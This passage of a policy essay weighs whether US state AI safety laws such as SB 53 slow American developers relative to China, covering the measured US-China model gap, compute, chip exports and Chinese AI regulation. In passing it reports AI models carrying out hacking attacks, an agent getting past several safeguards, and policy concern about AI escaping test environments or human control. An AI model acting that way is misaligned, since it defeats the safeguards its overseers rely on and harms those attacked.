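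Andreessen Horowitz made the claim about China in the description of *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026), a podcast with its co-founder Ben Horowitz. The description blames the Biden administration for favouring closed models while Chinese developers captured open-source AI. It claims that DeepSeek's models now run "inside every major US company and university lab", and that their weights will carry Chinese values around the world. "Every" is almost certainly an exaggeration, and the description offers no evidence for it. It also doesn't name a state bill.

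The objection is strong in the case of SB 1047. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither for the copies that other people hold. A rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is so much harder to satisfy for an open model that cautious lawyers might have advised a company to keep its best weights private. The bill exempted downloaded copies from the shutdown requirement, but that didn't remove this problem.

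The argument has much less force against SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. They don't restrict release, so a company can publish its weights with the same report it would write for a closed model. The timing doesn't fit either, because by 22 January 2026, three weeks after SB 53 took effect, Bove was already describing DeepSeek's models as matching or beating Western ones at some reasoning tasks. People had chosen Chinese open models for reasons that predated the law, probably including price and the fact that most leading American companies earn money by keeping their weights private. Opponents could show that the laws made this worse by finding an American company that withheld weights because of them.

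### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is little official information about how companies have complied. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California as still making basic choices, including which companies the rules should apply to, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The burden on companies could grow if officials demand more detail.

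The law's first big test showed that it was narrow. State officials said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto the stronger bill. An opponent could fairly question the purpose of a law that misses an event like this, but the law's narrowness also makes it harder to believe that it is holding developers back.

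Enforcement has also relied on other powers. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack, then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general and doesn't mention SB 53. Tom's Hardware noted that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation.

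OpenAI now wants a stronger law. In August 2026, it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into someone else's systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had previously opposed SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A company would be unlikely to ask for a stronger law if it expected the law to make it lose the race. But OpenAI also had good reason to look responsible, because its own models had just carried out an embarrassing attack. A large company may also be able to afford rules that would hurt a smaller competitor, as Andreessen's bootlegger theory predicts.

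California went further in the autumn. Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two more bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Evidence from 2026 therefore reflects the light version of California's rules, which may not last.

Investors are still funding AI companies in California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper describes this as both about 90 percent of the national total and three times as much as all other states combined, which would be 75 percent. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the prediction that regulation would drive the industry out. But investors funded AI because they expected enormous profits,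 and a law with a $1 million fine was unlikely to deter them.

American models also kept improving at about the usual rate. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. If the law had delayed developers by six months, we would expect the later score to be about seven points below the trend, unless something else had sped them up. A two-day delay would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to see in the index.

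### The pauses that developers chose

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work by more than Alexander's estimate for the state laws. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got past several safeguards.

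Two weeks is about six times the roughly two-day delay from losing 1 percent of compute. The comparison is rough, because the companies paused only some of their work and their researchers could do other things. Still, both companies knew about Chinese competition and decided a delay of weeks was worth it. It would be odd to accept that decision but call a two-day delay surrender.

An opponent could reply that a company can choose when to pause and can resume as soon as it has fixed the problem, while a legislature can't respond nearly as fast. I think that is a good argument against a law that imposes a fixed pause. It doesn't apply to a law that lets each company set its own rules.

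SB 53 may have contributed to the pauses. It penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a company that has promised in its framework to stop work at a certain level of danger has a legal reason to stop as well as a practical one. There is no public evidence that this happened. If it did, some of the time lost in 2026 was due to the law, and companies might respond by promising less in their next frameworks.

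The law could have had other effects that nobody outside the companies would notice. The delays that made the news in 2026 followed safety incidents, but a four-day delay while lawyers checked a report wouldn't have been covered. We also can't compare the leading American developers with a similar group that the law didn't cover, and a huge rise in spending on AI could have hidden a modest slowdown. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect yet. To find a small delay, a researcher would need the companies' internal schedules, showing when each model was ready and what held it up.

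## How close is China, and what decides the gap?

If a law delays American developers by a few days, how much that matters depends on how far ahead they are. Measures published in 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, which he gave on television in June, is in the upper part of that range. The estimate was reasonable, even if one disagrees with the conclusions he drew from it.

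### What the measures compare

Epoch AI measures the gap most directly, by comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same score on its Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Most newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI found that the best open models had been about four months behind since January 2026. People often treat this gap as China's lag, because the strongest open models now come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), while the strongest closed ones are American.

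The open-weight lag can differ from the Chinese lag. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, but Chinese companies would be no further ahead. And if a Chinese company kept its best model private, the open-weight lag would make China look further behind than it is. The distinction hardly mattered in April 2026, since Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. It mattered much more in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 finding that open models were only about three months behind, less than half the average Chinese lag. This was probably in part because Meta, an American company, had published some of the best open models of the preceding years.

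The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests individual AI models, including Chinese ones. It judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber tasks.

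*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking ability, using two kinds of test. In the first, models tried 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer network tests than short tasks, and because a model can stall on a long attack through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

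AISI's estimate of four to seven months was a real narrowing from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap widened over the summer. But there is no sign so far that it is "collapsing exponentially" and will soon disappear, as one engineer told NDTV in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

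| Measure | What it compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Capabilities Index, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | One Chinese model and American ones | About 8 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | One Chinese model and American ones | About 6 months; 4 on cyber | CAISI |
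| Hacking tests, summer 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Open and closed models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | Open and closed models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The latest estimate is also the least favourable to China. On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

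### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the gap differ partly because of how people calculate it. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: measure the gap from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, measure it from the one that scored just below, or fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare the lines.

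The choice can change the estimate by months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 that August. Kimi was five months behind if we count from Gemini and more than eight if we count from GPT-5. Interpolating linearly between the two American models gives about seven months. The scores are also uncertain, since Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

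The measured gap also depends on which tests the models take. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That figure may be somewhat too high, because people running private tests often rent Chinese models from third-party hosts, which may run them badly.

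CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that pattern. According to the Russian-language report *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (takoekino.pro, 2026), two of CAISI's nine tests were private, and the gap was largest on those two. On one of them, a hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek about 32. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek was one percentage point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Critics complained that nobody outside CAISI could repeat the private tests. The complaint is fair, because CAISI is a government office that may want American models to look good, but it is also much harder for developers to game a test they can't see.

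The Decoder noted that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Two months later, CAISI measured a gap of six months for GLM-5.2, down from eight, which doesn't fit a steady widening either. The gap grows whenever an American company releases a better model and shrinks whenever a Chinese company does, so one release is weak evidence of a trend.

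The gap can also be measured by how long ago America was where China is now, or by how far ahead America is today. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, calculated in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model by then scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51. When the leader has just made a large jump, the time lag stays small while the gap in scores grows.

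Percentages make the gap look misleadingly small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent, which the state newspaper called the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, the average open-weight gap of 8 points is only 5 percent of GPT-5.5's score, but Epoch AI notes that it is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover.

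None of these measures includes price, which matters more to many customers than a few months of progress. Running one of AISI's network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company might choose a cheaper Chinese model even though it knows the American one is better, so China could win a large share of the market while staying six months behind. The state frontier laws would contribute little to that unless they made American models noticeably more expensive.

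### Kimi K3

For a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, China appeared to have caught up. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the first Chinese model to lead the front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app) ranking on Arena, where people compare the work of two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reported that people preferred Kimi K3's work about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 came third, behind those two models, on a combined index of nine tests. Some of its other impressive results came from Moonshot's own presentation.

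Sacks responded the next day, writing that America was "tying itself in knots" and that "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He blamed bans on new data centers and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*, a Romanian report, also quotes him complaining about the growing number of state regulations. In a statement to Axios, Sacks warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". His comments make the full combined argument and add the bootlegger argument, this time with a new Chinese model to point to.

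The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation within a week. One of the tests they used, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels of that test and was well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did beat GLM-5.2, which made it the strongest open model at hacking, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The result is narrower than the headlines suggest because it only covers hacking, and a model that is poor at hacking can still be excellent at building websites. But it does show that Kimi K3 had not caught up with the leading American models in every area.

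In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Moonshot's model was at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess was six. He thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability, partly because testers had run it at maximum effort, which uses far more computing than most people would pay for. Much of the improvement came from making the model bigger, and he didn't expect Moonshot to be able to do that again for a while. An unofficial calculation put Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

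This last point bears on Sacks's argument, because if regulation had started to erode America's lead, American models should have fallen below their own trend, and they hadn't. Few rules that could have had this effect were in force. In July 2026, SB 53 was the only state frontier law that applied to anyone. Anthropic had proposed a power to block unsafe models five weeks earlier, but it had not become law.

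When Sacks posted on the subject again, in answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, he drew a reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Marcus didn't dispute CAISI's findings, but he denied that regulation explained China's progress, and he thought America should at least consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war. Sacks might answer that he was warning about regulation's future effects, which the record of SB 53 can't disprove. His post makes some sense as a warning about federal approval or data centers, but Kimi K3 isn't evidence for it, since Moonshot would presumably have built the same model if no American state had passed a law.

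### Compute, copying and money

America's largest advantage is in computing power. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much as China in late 2025, a lead he thought was worth one to two years of progress. He wrote that the well-known Chinese models had mostly been trained on American chips, some stockpiled before US export controls took hold in 2023 and some smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China is building its own chip industry, but he expected catching up to take a decade or more.

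The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. As Alexander reports the results, the United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much. In one scenario with even looser export rules, China would add more than the United States.

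We can convert these ratios into time as we did the cost of compliance, using the same fivefold yearly growth in compute. A country with *r* times as much compute is then ln(*r*) / ln(5) years ahead.

| Projection for 2026 | American advantage in added compute | What it is worth in time |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 26 months |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 17 months |
| Smuggling continues and safety laws cost American developers 2% | 9.8 times | 17 months, less 5 days |
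| Large chip sales to China | About 2 times | 5 months |

On these figures, smuggling shortens America's lead by more than eight months, and large chip sales by another year. A 2 percent compliance cost shortens it by five days. Even at 10 percent, the loss would be 24 days, about a fifteenth of the loss from chip sales. Alexander calls chip sales "orders of magnitude worse than any safety regulation". That is true of SB 53 but too strong as a general claim, because a six-month halt that only America observed would do damage on the same scale as smuggling.

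The times in the table shouldn't be taken literally. By the formula, a tenfold advantage would put America 17 months ahead, but the measured gap is less than half of that. One reason is that several American companies share the national advantage and use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese company that concentrates on one large model can get closer than the national totals suggest. Chip sales and compliance costs would therefore probably both change the real gap by less than the formula implies, though chip sales would still matter far more than compliance costs.

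Another reason is copying, since distilling a better model's answers is much cheaper than finding out independently how to produce them. Epoch's estimates of training compute are consistent with copying playing a large role, though some are very rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. General improvements in training methods over those months would account for some of the difference in compute. Alexander doesn't think Chinese developers are any more efficient than American ones, since each side's advances soon reach the other.

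thezvi thought that Moonshot had clearly distilled Anthropic's Claude models for Kimi K3, but that this was nowhere near the whole explanation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking. One plausible reason is that American companies block requests for working attacks, so there are few such answers to copy. If that is right, safeguards that some Americans see as a handicap are protecting part of the lead.

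Copying also weakens the claim that a delay in America lets China catch up by the same amount of time. Suppose a law makes an American company release a model a week late. A Chinese company that was waiting to distil the model also starts a week late, so the American company's lead over it shrinks by much less than a week. This argument doesn't apply to research that Chinese companies do independently. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, said after Kimi K3's release that it was a genuinely capable model.

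America also leads in capital. The Stanford report that Caixin Global summarised put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, and counted 50 notable American models to China's 30. Talent is more evenly spread, since the same report credited China with 41 percent of the top papers. Sacks has a stronger case on energy than on safety laws. New data centers need a lot of electricity, and Alexander notes that China is already ahead at building infrastructure such as solar power. Local bans on data centers could slow the growth of American compute, which a rule about publishing safety reports can't do. But people oppose data centers mainly because of electricity bills, noise and water, so repealing every frontier AI law wouldn't end that opposition.

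### Selling chips while opposing safety laws

Some of the people who warn most loudly that safety laws will help China also want to sell China more chips. Alexander's main example is Sacks, who opposed controls on chip exports while he was at the White House. Sacks was open about this, and his statement on Kimi K3 praised Trump's approach for being "pro-export". Alexander argues that people who really wanted to protect the lead would focus mostly on chips, where the stakes are enormous, and would hardly think about safety reports. He suspects that those who warn about safety laws disliked regulation first and found the argument about China afterwards. thezvi is even harsher, calling it "actively suicidal" to respond to good Chinese models by offering China the compute to build better ones.

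The best reply is that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to buy from Huawei or write software for Huawei's chips, and America keeps both the revenue and some influence. Cutting them off gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market. Alexander answers that China has long wanted to make its own chips and won't stop just because imports are available. It could use American chips while developing its own. He also points out that while chips are scarce, an American company can't use a chip that goes to China.

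Alexander considers two more replies. The first is that a shortage forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. He asks whether the people who say this would welcome safety laws a hundred times stricter, which would force the same efficiency on Americans. He says they wouldn't, because nobody really believes that shortages are good for you. The second reply is that too large a lead might frighten China into a much greater effort, so America should keep its lead modest. Someone who believes this can't also object to a law because it might shrink the lead slightly.

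The argument about dependence holds up better than these two, since it treats the race as a contest over whose chips the world uses. It is coherent, and reasonable people hold it. But its supporters must accept a smaller lead in models in exchange for market share, and on the Institute for Progress's figures they could give up as much as a year. Someone who would make that trade doesn't think every month is decisive, so he can't reject a safety law merely because it causes a five-day delay. He has to argue that the law's benefits don't justify the delay. His case then rests almost entirely on the "doomer" charge, because the China charge has become so small.

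Many supporters of safety laws are more consistent on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten, a *Washington Examiner* article said "effective altruists" in Washington were responsible for some of the strongest bills to preserve America's lead in AI.

The administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress scenario in which the American advantage falls to about 2 times assumes newer chips, so the H200 decision probably did less damage than that scenario implies. Approval also doesn't mean that large sales followed. Almost a year later, Ahmed still listed export controls first among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

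## Are Chinese developers free of AI rules?

Scott Jennings was wrong to write in September 2026 that China "speeds ahead with zero regulation". Chinese companies have had to follow rules written for generative AI since August 2023. Townhall also quoted him as saying that the Chinese are "not gonna slow down on anything". That claim is harder to check, because a company can obey a rule without losing time.

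In a more careful version of the claim, China does regulate AI, but only to protect the Communist Party. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), wrote in a newspaper column in late 2026 that she often hears this from Western commentators, and that people use it to block new safeguards in the United States. This version is much closer to the truth, though some of China's newer rules and plans don't fit it.

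### One chatbot, from training to release

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow rules set mainly by the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government agencies issued together in 2023. The chatbot must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. The company must also prevent discrimination, respect privacy and copyright, and get its training data from lawful sources.

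*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how a company can show that it has done this. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The standard is only a recommendation, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but its introduction says it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble filing.

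Under the standard, the company samples each source of data before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It samples again after collecting, then filters the data it keeps. The standard lists 31 risks to look for in data and answers, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, defamation, unfair competition and unhelpful answers.

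Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of those risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics would do badly. The company has to update all these questions every month, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week.

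Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and the company must file its algorithm with the authorities. Samm Sacks describes the filing process as a review before release, mainly to check that models comply with censorship rules. The 2023 measures set no deadline for officials to finish, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait.

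The company's obligations continue after release. A mandatory labelling standard, in force since September 2025, requires visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. If the chatbot produces something illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the chatbot to break the law, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The recommended standard also calls for the company to assess the model again after an important update.

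If the company adds a virtual friend or partner, it also has to follow the rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the company must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch and another when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. It can't offer virtual partners to minors. If a user shows signs of addiction, it has to display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. It must also contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems likely to commit suicide. The fines are small, at most about $30,000, but officials can order the company to stop offering the service. Ordinary work assistants and customer-service bots are exempt.

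The 2023 measures rely on several laws for penalties, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law took effect in January 2026 and added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and monitoring risks. These are mostly tasks for the government, so the article adds little to what the company in Hangzhou has to do. But the amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million.

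Chinese officials do enforce some of these rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) found that enforcement had intensified, mostly because of labelling.

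### Catastrophic risk

China's 2023 measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under those measures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks created by internal use.

The 31 risks in the standard also don't specifically cover biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. "Promotion of terrorism" is on the list, but a model can give someone working instructions for a nerve agent without promoting anything. The 90 percent pass mark shows that the standard is mainly about content, since failing one time in ten is a nuisance when the chatbot slanders someone but a disaster when it helps with a nerve agent.

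The closest binding rule is a set of ethics review measures that ten agencies issued in April 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Before starting AI research that may endanger life, health or public order, among other things, the person in charge must submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan to an ethics committee. The committee considers whether users can control the system and intervene in it. It normally has 30 days to decide, and can reject the project or stop it later.

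Some projects need a second review by government-organised experts, which can take another 30 days. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake, and models that can influence public opinion. On paper, this is a heavier burden than any of the American state laws, because a Chinese project can spend two months waiting for permission to begin. But the committee that does the first review usually belongs to the company itself. A project can also skip the second review if it is subject to the generative AI rules and those rules already include an ethics check, which may exempt many chatbots.

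| SB 53 duty on large developers | Closest Chinese rule | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | Risk assessment and emergency plan for the ethics committee | Covers ethical risks in general; no duty to publish |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments by release | Security assessment before launch | Concentrates on content; goes to officials |
| Report critical safety incidents | Report illegal content and illegal use | No category for a model that escapes control |
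| Assess risks from internal use | Ethics review of research | No required tests for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Protect whistleblowers | Channels for reporting ethics violations | No stated protection from retaliation |

China's non-binding documents are much closer to SB 53. Two days before Jennings posted his claim, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. A 2024 national safety framework addressed loss of control, and its 2025 successor added principles to stop AI from escaping human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Mills reports that a third version, in September 2026, extended the framework to AI agents and open-source models.

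Samm Sacks adds that a report linked to the Cyberspace Administration, also from September, warned of attacks on power and health systems and of a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and called for testing before deployment. She thought a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo on AI safety, so it is hard to argue that Chinese officials care only about censorship. However, companies are not legally required to follow such a report.

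Voluntary promises have the same weakness. Z.ai and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks and define risks they would not accept. SB 53 made much the same promise a legal duty for large developers, but China hasn't done so.

China may soon have a law covering AI models from development to use. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said it was speeding up the legislation. He said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report. Such a requirement could closely resemble SB 53, depending on the details. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under looser rules.

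### Do the rules slow Chinese companies?

Samm Sacks's conversations in China are the best evidence that rules there constrain companies. In the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with the rules on companion chatbots. Some removed their AI agents from app stores. Jennings was therefore wrong that the Chinese wouldn't slow down on anything, although withdrawing companion chatbots does little to slow research on frontier models.

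Others doubt that companies take the rules very seriously. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the labelling and sampling procedures rigorous but says it is unclear how far companies will follow them while rushing out new models. In the 2023 measures, the government promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation and gives development and security equal weight. It can therefore overlook a missed keyword update at a company it wants to succeed. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that happens, since companies mostly deal with the regulator in private.

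The conflict between control and industrial policy is easiest to see in the export controls that Beijing proposed on 16 October 2026. They would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists technologies that the draft would ban from export entirely, including AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. These are some of the dangers that worry American safety advocates, but the draft wouldn't stop a company from building such AI or using it in China.

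The licensing rules are only a draft, though companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) expected the restrictions to hamper development, because Chinese companies are training ever larger models, with Alibaba planning models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But the government has promised streamlined procedures for open-source AI, including automatic licences, and Colville wonders whether the controls will add much more than paperwork. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that already published technology is exempt, so the draft might even prompt companies to publish large models sooner, before the rules are final.

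The combined argument holds only if rules slow Chinese developers less than American ones. For a public chatbot, that is probably false if we compare Chinese rules only with SB 53, because a Chinese company must run many more tests and satisfy a censor before launch. For research inside a laboratory, the comparison depends on how strict Chinese ethics committees are in practice, and there is little public evidence about that.

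### Would the American laws apply to a Chinese model?

SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign companies. It covers anyone who trains a model above its computing threshold, and it treats letting other people use, modify or copy the model as deployment. The law would cover a Chinese company that offered such a model to Californians and, at least on paper, one that only published the weights for download. The heavier duties would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Alibaba is far above that line, while a young company below it would have only the lighter duties. New York's amended law uses the same thresholds and would also require a large Chinese developer to register before offering a frontier model in the state.

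In practice, the laws don't seem to cover any Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk reported that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had an estimated training compute above the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest were at roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. Chinese companies would cross the threshold if they got enough chips, so the laws could start to cover their models without being changed.

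This gives opponents grounds for a much better complaint than "zero regulation". Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, yet an American company has to follow SB 53 while its Chinese rival doesn't. ChinaTalk notes that many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for any given task, so training compute understates their abilities. The complaint is fair, but it supports a lower compute threshold or a test of what models can do at least as much as it supports repeal.

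Downloadable models create another gap. Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. If a Californian company rents one from Amazon, Amazon isn't the developer under SB 53, because it didn't train the model. If someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, California can't recall that copy, no matter who developed the model.

The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it came closest to covering Chinese models that the compute threshold misses. It counted a model as a frontier model if the developer had distilled it from one above the main thresholds and spent more than $5 million on computing. This clause might have covered a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the blogger thezvi thought the company had partly distilled from Claude. However, the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.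 New York would also have had to prove the distillation, and most of the evidence would have been in China, where companies need official approval to give stored data to a foreign court or investigator.

The amendments of March 2026 replaced New York's definition of a frontier model with one based on California's, which has no separate test for distilled models. The change made the law easier for American companies, but it also removed New York's test for distilled models, the provision most likely to cover a cheap Chinese copy of an American model.

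Even if a Chinese company were clearly covered, collecting a penalty would be difficult. California's attorney general would have to sue, and an American court can hear the case only if the company has enough connection with the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough, but putting weights on a public website might not be. If California won, it could try to collect from the company's American bank accounts, subsidiaries or customer payments. A company with none of these could ignore the judgment, since Chinese courts are very unlikely to collect a fine for California. China's regulator has a simpler remedy against foreign developers, which SB 53 does not give California. It can have a foreign AI service blocked under China's 2023 measures if the service breaks Chinese rules.

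## Is China behind the calls for AI regulation in the United States?

Some opponents of AI regulation warn that it would help China and also claim that Beijing is promoting or paying for American resistance to AI. Some evidence of money and fake accounts appeared in 2026, but nearly all of it is about data centers.

### The "Data Center Bandwagon"

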